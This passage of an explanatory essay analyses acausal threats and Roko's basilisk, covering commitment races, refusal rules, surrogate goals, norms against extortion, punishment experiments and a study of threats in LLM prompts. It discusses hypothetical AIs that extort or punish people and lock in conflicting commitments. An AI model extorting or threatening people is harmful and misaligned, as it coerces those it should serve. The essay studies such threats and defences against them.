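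Refusal policies can conflict even if nobody intends to make a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to resisting bullying and punishing it heavily, but define it differently. One defines it as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

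Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, and B can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each side 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.25 and B 3.75, which is 62.5 per cent of each side's maximum. If A follows the second rule and B the first, together they claim 11.25 units. Each regards the other as the bully, and their commitments lead them to fight.

One proposed solution is to make a commitment before thinking about the other side. A target who hasn't worked out what the punisher will do can't adapt to it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defended this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in it. He still thought his proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

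### Accepting an unfair demand most of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents that "act like idiots" when they meet a committed opponent get into commitment races. LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes his alternative, which he proposed for commitment races in general. Two players have $10 to divide. The first demands $6 and will leave both with nothing if the second refuses. The second thinks $5 each is fair, so she agrees with a probability slightly below 5 in 6. The first player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so demanding $6 is no better than asking for a fair share.

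The same rule works for larger demands. Whatever the first player asks for, the second agrees just rarely enough to keep his average below $5:

| Demand | Chance of agreement (just under) | Average for the player who agrees or refuses | Average amount lost to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always agrees | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83 per cent | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71 per cent | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 62 per cent | $1.25 | $3.75 |
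| $9 | 56 per cent | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Committing himself early doesn't help the first player. He can make it impossible for himself to accept $5, but the second player's rule already takes demands for more into account. Following the rule lowers her own payoff. Against a demand of $6, she averages $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by always agreeing.

This rule also makes honest disagreements about fairness less destructive. In the division of 10 units, B would accept A's claim to 6.25 just under 80 per cent of the time, instead of always fighting over it. They would fight less often over a smaller disagreement. If A claimed only 5.1, B would accept 98 per cent of the time.

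A pure threat differs from dividing a sum of money because the punisher's fair share is nothing. In the two-move game, the threat is unprofitable only if the target complies less than 1 time in 11. For the punisher in the running example, the limit is about 1 time in 100,000, so targets would have to refuse almost every time.

The rule also depends on the other side responding to it. A player who demands $6 whatever happens still gets nearly $5 on average, and about one time in six both players get nothing. Yudkowsky's rule removes the reward for making unfair demands, so it deters agents that make them for the reward.

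### When refusal doesn't protect the target

A punisher may predict people's behaviour so crudely that no individual's policy affects the prediction. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and that the English tend to take two. A punisher in the two-move game that knew only a target's nationality would threaten everyone from a country where 20 per cent of people gave in. A firm refuser from that country would get the same threat and lose 100 units by refusing.

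Refusal also has no effect on a punisher that isn't trying to gain compliance. If it enjoys revenge, it will punish defiers whether or not anyone gives in, and someone who ignores its warning loses 100 units to save 10. A punisher therefore has a reason to disguise its threats as warnings. It even has a reason to acquire a taste for punishing, which would turn its threats into real warnings, so Schwarz's vengeful streak can be as useful to the blackmailer as to his victim.

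To avoid such mistakes, the target must be able to recognise a threat, and the tests for that depend on disputed baselines. If she counts too many proposals as threats, she will turn down good bargains and get into fights like the one between Kokotajlo's two AIs. If she counts too few, punishers will word their demands to get past her definition.

The target may also doubt that she would hold out. In the two-move game, a small doubt makes no difference. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she would give in, the punisher loses 2.25 units on average by threatening her, so it leaves her alone. If the chance is 20 per cent, the punisher gains 6 units on average, so it threatens her. She then gives in a fifth of the time and takes the punishment otherwise, for an average loss of 82 units, compared with 10 if she always gave in. A target who expects to waver that much, and knows that the punisher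 can tell, would do better to give in from the start.

That is a problem for targets whose resolve a punisher can measure. A person today who refuses an acausal threat receives no demand and faces no deadline, so she doesn't have to hold out against anybody. She refuses by doing what she would have done anyway.

### Giving the punisher something else to threaten

Some threats will be made by mistake, so it would help if carrying them out did less damage. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), proposed that an agent adopt an additional, "meaningless" goal, in the hope that punishers will threaten that goal instead. For example, the countess might come to care as much about a worthless vase as about her reputation. The baron could then threaten to smash the vase. She would pay just as readily, but if the threat failed and he carried it out, only the vase would be lost.

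Suppose that in the two-move game one threat in ten fails because each side has misjudged the other. The target loses an average of 19 units, 9 from complying and 10 from being punished. With a surrogate goal, she behaves the same way, but the punishment no longer harms anything she originally cared about, so her real loss is 9. If the punisher loses 4 units by attacking the surrogate, instead of 5 by carrying out the original threat, its average gain rises from 44.5 to 44.6, which gives it a reason to prefer the new threat.

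The punisher must still lose enough by carrying out the new threat, though, or it will threaten more targets. If it would lose 5 by smashing the vase, it threatens only targets who are more than 9 per cent likely to comply. If it would lose 4, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and if it would lose nothing, it threatens everybody. The target therefore needs to know how much the punisher would lose by carrying out each threat. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information of this kind as one of two main obstacles.

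The punisher also has to believe the goal is real. If it suspects that the countess is only pretending to care about the vase, it will go back to threatening her reputation. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) looks at ways to make AI agents built on language models respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The paper notes that, unlike committing an agent never to give in, surrogate goals don't harm the other side or require anyone to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

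Caspar Oesterheld had suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering. He and Conitzer later developed a general theory of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

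The word "safe" means that nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can let Alice and Bob either play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on whether they would crash, and game theory doesn't determine that. But some pairs of games can be compared without knowing how they will be played. Suppose a crash does less harm in a second version of Chicken, but the players act as if it were just as bad, so their incentives are exactly the same. If they play both versions the same way, the second can't turn out worse for either of them.

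*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states this assumption, that players will reach corresponding outcomes in two games that differ only in their labels. The paper studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses *renegotiation* instead. Each side submits a program that bargains as it normally would, but if the result would be wasteful, both programs replace it with an outcome that is better for both sides. If the baron and the countess had submitted such programs, their incompatible commitments could have led to a settlement instead of a scandal.

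DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that these methods don't require the two sides to agree on what is fair, so they might prevent some of the conflicts that Kokotajlo fears. DiGiovanni adds that agents may not adopt them, because an AI might already have locked in a commitment that rules them out, or one side might weaken the other's incentive to agree.

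People threatened by an agent that doesn't exist yet can make little use of this, because they can't rewrite their own goals or submit a program to the punisher. An AI whose code others could read would be better able to do both.

### Norms against extortion

The countess's brother, the archduke, could also protect her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. If the baron takes this threat as a fixed fact, he gives up the plan, even though the countess would have paid. The archduke's threat works only if he is in the same position over the baron as the baron is over the countess.

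Many agents might act together against threats, as the archduke does alone. Yudkowsky calls an agent that threatens to bring about the opposite of what its target values a "utility-function inverter". In the article on the basilisk, he suggests that sane agents would want to destroy such agents because nobody wants to live in a reality full of them, but would not invert the inverters' values in return.

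In "Acausal normalcy" (2023), Andrew Critch expects that agents able to reason about one another without contact would mostly follow general norms rather than spend their time on one-to-one deals and threats. Many kinds of agents could work out the same norms independently, as they could with mathematics. Critch thinks respect for other agents' boundaries is probably one of these norms, and that ordinary human decency is a reasonable guide to the rest. An agent that extorted people would then break a norm that many others had reason to uphold.

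One objection is that norms against extortion may cover only powerful agents. These agents can gain by promising not to extort one another, since each could otherwise seriously harm the others. Humans have much less to offer in return. Kokotajlo notes that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are, which would give those AIs less reason to refrain from extortion.

Strong agents might still protect weak ones. Some might care about the victims. Others might not know whether they will one day meet somebody far stronger, and so might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on strength. The protection wouldn't have to be very reliable. In the running example, punishing is worthwhile only if the punisher loses no more than one ten-thousandth of its resources to retaliation on average, so if retaliation would take 1 per cent of them, a chance of just over 1 in 100 is enough to deter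 it.

In a world where the punisher has no equals, nobody can retaliate directly. But the finite-cost argument works only if the punisher cares about other worlds, and agents in those worlds could make it worse off there, for instance by leaving less room for its goals. Whether they would do this for people who can do nothing for them depends on their values, which the theory of threats doesn't determine.

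## Experiments with unseen and uncheckable punishment

A punisher that cares only about what it gains from punishing has good reason to bluff. But people sometimes punish for other reasons, and they can fear punishments they never see. Economists and psychologists have measured both tendencies, mostly with small sums of money.

### Punishing people who won't find out

Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, put 132 people from the Boston area into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens, worth 3 cents each. Players chose how many tokens to keep and how many to contribute to a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, while the group's total rose by 0.6. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could pay one token to take three away from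 another member. The game lasted ten rounds, with new, randomly chosen groups each round.

In the ordinary version, players learned after every round how much the others had taken from them, while in the hidden version they learned only the total, after the tenth round. A selfish player would never pay to punish in either version, and in the hidden version punishing also couldn't teach a free rider to contribute more in the remaining rounds.

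Players still punished in the hidden version. In an average round, about 35 per cent of them punished somebody, compared with about 24 per cent in the ordinary version. They also contributed more of their tokens, 60 to 65 per cent compared with 35 to 45 per cent.

A player who contributed 10 tokens less than the rest of her group saved 6 tokens. By the paper's estimates, she lost about 3 extra tokens to punishment in the ordinary version and 6.6 in the hidden one. Free riding was therefore profitable on average when players could see the punishments and slightly unprofitable when they couldn't. Players in the hidden version then found out their total losses and played another ten rounds. Their contributions followed much the same pattern as before, which suggests they had guessed the risk fairly well.

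Fudenberg and Pathak wanted to know why anyone paid to punish. Some players might have treated a single meeting as the start of a long relationship, and punished in the hope of earning more later. Others might have wanted to make free riders behave better towards their next partners. Both motives should weaken when the victim doesn't know about the punishment, but players punished no less. Nearly a third still punished in the last round. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, in a broad sense of "enjoy" that includes anger and a desire for retribution.

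About as many people punished in the final round of the second set as had earlier, even though no rounds remained in which behaviour could improve. Earlier, players could have hoped that the totals announced after round ten would improve behaviour in the second set.

The finding that hiding punishment increases contributions is less secure. It comes from two sessions with ordinary punishment and four with hidden punishment, and in one of the hidden sessions, players contributed no more than in the ordinary ones. Fudenberg and Pathak had no explanation for the increase.

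Glöckner, Kube and Nicklisch (2014), in *The joint benefits of observed and unobserved social sanctions*, ran a similar game in Bonn with 92 people in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. They found no significant difference between hidden and visible punishment in how much people contributed or punished. Groups that could use both did better than groups that had only one. Groups with both also spent less on punishment, an average of 0.68 points compared with 1.29 for visible punishment alone and 1.51 for hidden, but with only seven or eight groups in each condition, this difference could be due to chance. Visible punishment seems to have had more effect on people who suspected they would also receive hidden punishment.

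These experiments support the desire for revenge as one reason a punisher might follow through. Many people will give up money to punish someone even when the punishment can no longer do any good. But in Boston, between 15 and 50 per cent of players, depending on the session, punished nobody in ten rounds. Those who did punish were nearly always reacting to someone who had just contributed less than the others.

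### Unseen is different from unlikely

Players in the hidden version couldn't see the punishments, but they knew that the other players existed and could punish, and that the experimenter would deduct the money. They had to guess only how often punishment would happen, and they could presumably base that guess on their past experience with people.

Uncertain enforcement has a different effect. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, tested a game of the same kind in which a punishment might not take effect. The option to punish did not increase cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riders often went unpunished. Sousa concludes that people have to use punishment for others to fear it.

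Net risk can reconcile this result with the Boston one, in which players feared punishments they had never seen. In the hidden version, a player who contributed 10 tokens too few saved 6 tokens and lost 6.6 to punishment. If only one punishment in ten had taken effect, the average loss would have fallen to 0.66 tokens and free riding would have been very profitable. People can fear a punishment they can't see if they think it is likely enough. The target of an acausal threat has to judge that likelihood without knowing whether the punisher exists.

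### Taking an unreliable report at face value

In Berlin, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Bagwell's theorem about slightly unreliable reports on 142 people, as they describe in the 1998 version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. A leader chose between a tough move and an ordinary one, and a follower then gave way or resisted. The payoffs were in German marks, with the leader's first:

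| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is ordinary** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower should give way to a tough leader and resist an ordinary one. The leader does best when he is ordinary and the follower gives way anyway, so he has the same temptation to bluff as the punisher.

Some followers saw the leader's move, while others got a report of it that was right 99 or 90 per cent of the time. The leader hid his real choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip from an urn to decide whether the report on the outside would be true. Players changed partners every round.

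Most leaders with an unreliable report were tough by the fifth round, although Bagwell's theorem predicts that they would give up being tough. With the 99 per cent report, 19 of the 20 leaders were tough by then, and 18 of their followers gave way. With the 90 per cent report, only 7 of 20 leaders were tough at first, but this rose to 14 by the fifth round. In a separate ten-round session with the same report, the number of tough leaders rose from 3 to 9 out of 11.

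Followers mostly believed the report they read. When it said that the leader had been tough, they resisted in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 per cent). Followers who saw a tough move for themselves resisted slightly more often, in 10.4 per cent of cases.

So a punisher that can show its commitment fairly reliably could benefit from people's readiness to trust a report. But that benefit depends on how accurate the report is. If followers always act on a report that is 90 per cent accurate, a tough leader averages 4.48 marks and an ordinary one 3.52. At 75 per cent accuracy the two earn the same. If the report is no better than a coin toss, a tough leader averages 3.20 and an ordinary one 4.80, so the leader should bluff. A target today has no report about a future AI's commitments that is better than a coin toss, so Huck and Müller's experiment doesn't suggest that the AI would gain by keeping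 those commitments.

### Gods who punish

People have long believed in gods who punish wrongdoers, sometimes only after death. Believers can't inspect such a god or see what happens to others in the afterlife. But unlike the basilisk's targets, they usually have clear commandments and a community that has taught them those commandments since childhood.

Shariff and Norenzayan (2011), in *Mean Gods Make Good People*, asked whether fear of supernatural punishment keeps people honest when nobody is watching. Students took a computerised maths test and heard that a software glitch would reveal the right answer after a few seconds unless they pressed the space bar, so they could cheat by doing nothing. The University of Oregon's *Different views of God may influence academic cheating* (2011) reports that believing in God made no difference by itself, but students who thought of God as punishing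 cheated less, and those who thought of God as caring and forgiving cheated more.

The researchers measured these views of God but did not assign them. A strict upbringing could make someone both fear God and avoid cheating, even if the fear had no effect on cheating.

The same limit applies to larger studies outside universities. In "Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality" (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues studied 591 people in eight communities, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and villagers in Fiji. Each participant divided 30 coins between two cups, one for a distant stranger of the same religion and the other for either the participant or someone in the local community. For each coin, the participant silently chose a cup and then rolled a die, which determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other one. Nobody else could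 know which cup the participant had chosen, so she could cheat on every roll without being caught. Honest players would put an average of 15 coins in the stranger's cup, so a group that averaged fewer had probably cheated.

The researchers first interviewed people about local religion to choose which gods to ask about, usually an especially moralistic one and a less moralistic one. As the *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* explains, they then asked participants whether each god ever punishes people for their behaviour and whether it can influence what happens to people after death. People who described the more moralistic god as more punishing and more knowledgeable tended to give more coins to the distant stranger.

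In "Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies" (2019), Martin Lang and colleagues extended the research to 2,228 people in 15 societies. They again found that people who believed in more punishing and watchful gods favoured their own community less. How these people treated outsiders of other religions varied from place to place.

What the god cares about seems to matter less. *Gods are watching and so what?* found that people who spontaneously described their god as concerned with morality played more fairly at some sites, but not reliably across all of them. This doesn't refute the earlier findings about punishment, since someone can believe in a punishing god without listing moral behaviour among its main concerns.

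Experiments that change what people believe can separate cause from correlation, but researchers can't easily change someone's religion, so they have tried smaller changes in belief. In an earlier paper, Shariff and Norenzayan describe work by the psychologist Jesse Bering. Three-year-olds were less likely to open a forbidden box after hearing that an invisible "Princess Alice" was in the room. College students cheated less on a reasoning test after someone mentioned that a ghost had appeared in the testing room. Both studies suggest that an uncheckable watcher can affect behaviour, but neither included a threat of punishment.

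In Shariff and Norenzayan's 2007 experiments, people who had just unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave a stranger an average of $4.22 out of $10, compared with $1.84 for people who hadn't. But Gomes and McCullough repeated one of the experiments in 2015 with more than 400 people and found no difference. Shariff and others reviewed 93 experiments in 2016 and found an effect among religious participants but no reliable effect among nonreligious ones. In another reanalysis, whether any effect remained depended on the method used to correct for unpublished failures.

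The review *Religion and Morality* calls this kind of research "at least tentative" evidence and describes an experiment in which religious words flashed too quickly to notice made people pay more to punish unfairness, but only if they had previously donated to a religious organisation. Religious reminders seem to work, if they work at all, on people who already believe. These findings don't show that hearing about a new punisher would change a sceptic's behaviour.

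Even if fear of a punishing god makes people more honest, that is little evidence that an uncheckable punisher would really punish. The people in Lang's study included Christians, Hindus, Buddhists and people who honour their ancestors' spirits. These religions can't all be right about who punishes whom, so if belief affects conduct in so many of them, much of the effect must come from the belief alone. Responsiveness is therefore low, because people would give the same help if the punisher never punished, and perhaps even if it didn't exist.

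### Threats in a language model's prompt

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that AI models tend to do better when users threaten them. Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested this later that year in *Prompting Science Report 3*. They gave five models graduate-level science questions and a set of engineering questions, with and without added threats or promises of a tip, and asked each question 25 times.

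Threats and tips generally had no significant effect on accuracy. Some wordings raised accuracy on particular questions and lowered it on others, and nobody could predict which in advance. The models are now several generations old, so the results might differ with newer ones.

The test also measured accuracy rather than obedience, and a threat can't give a model an answer it doesn't know. A better test of the theory would use a threat to try to make a model do something it could do but would otherwise decline to do, and would vary how much evidence the model had that the threat was real.

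### People who worry about the basilisk

No experiment has tested the basilisk itself. The evidence is a few accounts by people who worry about it and people who have tried to help them. None of the accounts comes from a representative sample, and most don't describe what anyone did.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, by a LessWrong moderator, reports that in his experience a new user joins the forum about once a month because the basilisk or a similar idea frightens them. They write a post about it, other users explain why the threat doesn't work, and the new user comes back with an exception that nobody has addressed. The moderator found that no explanation really satisfied these new users.

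He also knows about a hundred people who take acausal reasoning seriously without being troubled by extortion. Some work on AI safety, and others have ordinary jobs and hobbies. Understanding the theory evidently need not frighten someone. But these are people he happens to know, and anyone badly frightened might have avoided the subject.

One reader who commented on his post had thought about such threats for about ten months. The reader thought the ideas might be dangerous and feared having already considered them in too much detail. Another article, which the moderator had recommended as reassuring, made the reader slightly more afraid. Yet the reader thought ignoring the threats seemed a good idea, and did not mention helping to create an AI.

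Distress is useful to a punisher only if it leads people to help. The frightened newcomers lose time and sleep looking for reassurance, which does nothing for the punisher. Roko wanted a different design for the AI, and Yudkowsky banned the topic from his forum. If the punisher wanted people to hear about its threat and build the AI, both responses worked against that aim.

The closest thing to a report of compliance is Roko's answer of "sure" when someone asked if he was buying lottery tickets for the sake of AI research. It is hard to tell how serious he was. He had planned to spend any winnings on making AI go well, so if he did buy tickets, he might have done so without the threat.

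A lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has complied. Anyone who changed jobs or gave money out of fear might be embarrassed to say so, or might think that talking about it would harm others. People who write to a forum also probably want to stop worrying, so those who complied quietly could be missing from the record.

### Does distress show that the threat works?

The April 2026 forum post relies heavily on the number of people who remain disturbed by the basilisk despite elaborate arguments against it. It infers that the basilisk argument probably has force and that some of these people seem likely to act on it, but it gives no example of anyone who has.

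One worried person a month is twelve a year, which isn't too small a number for the punisher. In the running example, it needs only ten people in a million to help because its threat is real. We can't turn the moderator's figure into a rate, because nobody knows how many people have heard the argument, and the figure leaves out everyone who worries in private. We also can't tell from this count whether any of the distressed people would help the punisher, or would have defied a bluffer.

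People can also be very distressed by a risk they consider tiny. A nervous passenger may grip the armrest even though she believes the plane is almost certainly safe. If she then boards her next flight as planned, her fear has not changed her decision. A target could lose sleep over a 1 in a million risk and still be right not to comply when her critical risk is 1 in 10,000.

The most interesting part of the post's case is that the distress persists. This could mean that the counterarguments are weak and that worried people have noticed. The moderator instead thinks that many of them are in a loop where worrying sustains their anxiety, or were already anxious for unrelated reasons and attached the anxiety to this idea.

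His explanation fits the pattern better. If people were responding to how good the arguments were, a good answer should reassure at least some of them and make the next objection harder to find. He describes newcomers who instead keep moving to new exceptions whatever the answer. People with health anxiety often do the same after a clear test result, and doctors don't treat their continuing worry as a sign of disease. If worry persists after both good and bad answers, we can't use it to judge the answers.

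He says he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and doesn't know what works. He guesses that things like sleep, exercise, time with friends and something else interesting to think about might help. When people have been anxious about the idea for more than a month, he would bet that depression or anxiety needing medical treatment is relevant in over 30 per cent of cases. He recommends seeing a psychiatrist or therapist if the thoughts become intrusive. One commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help.
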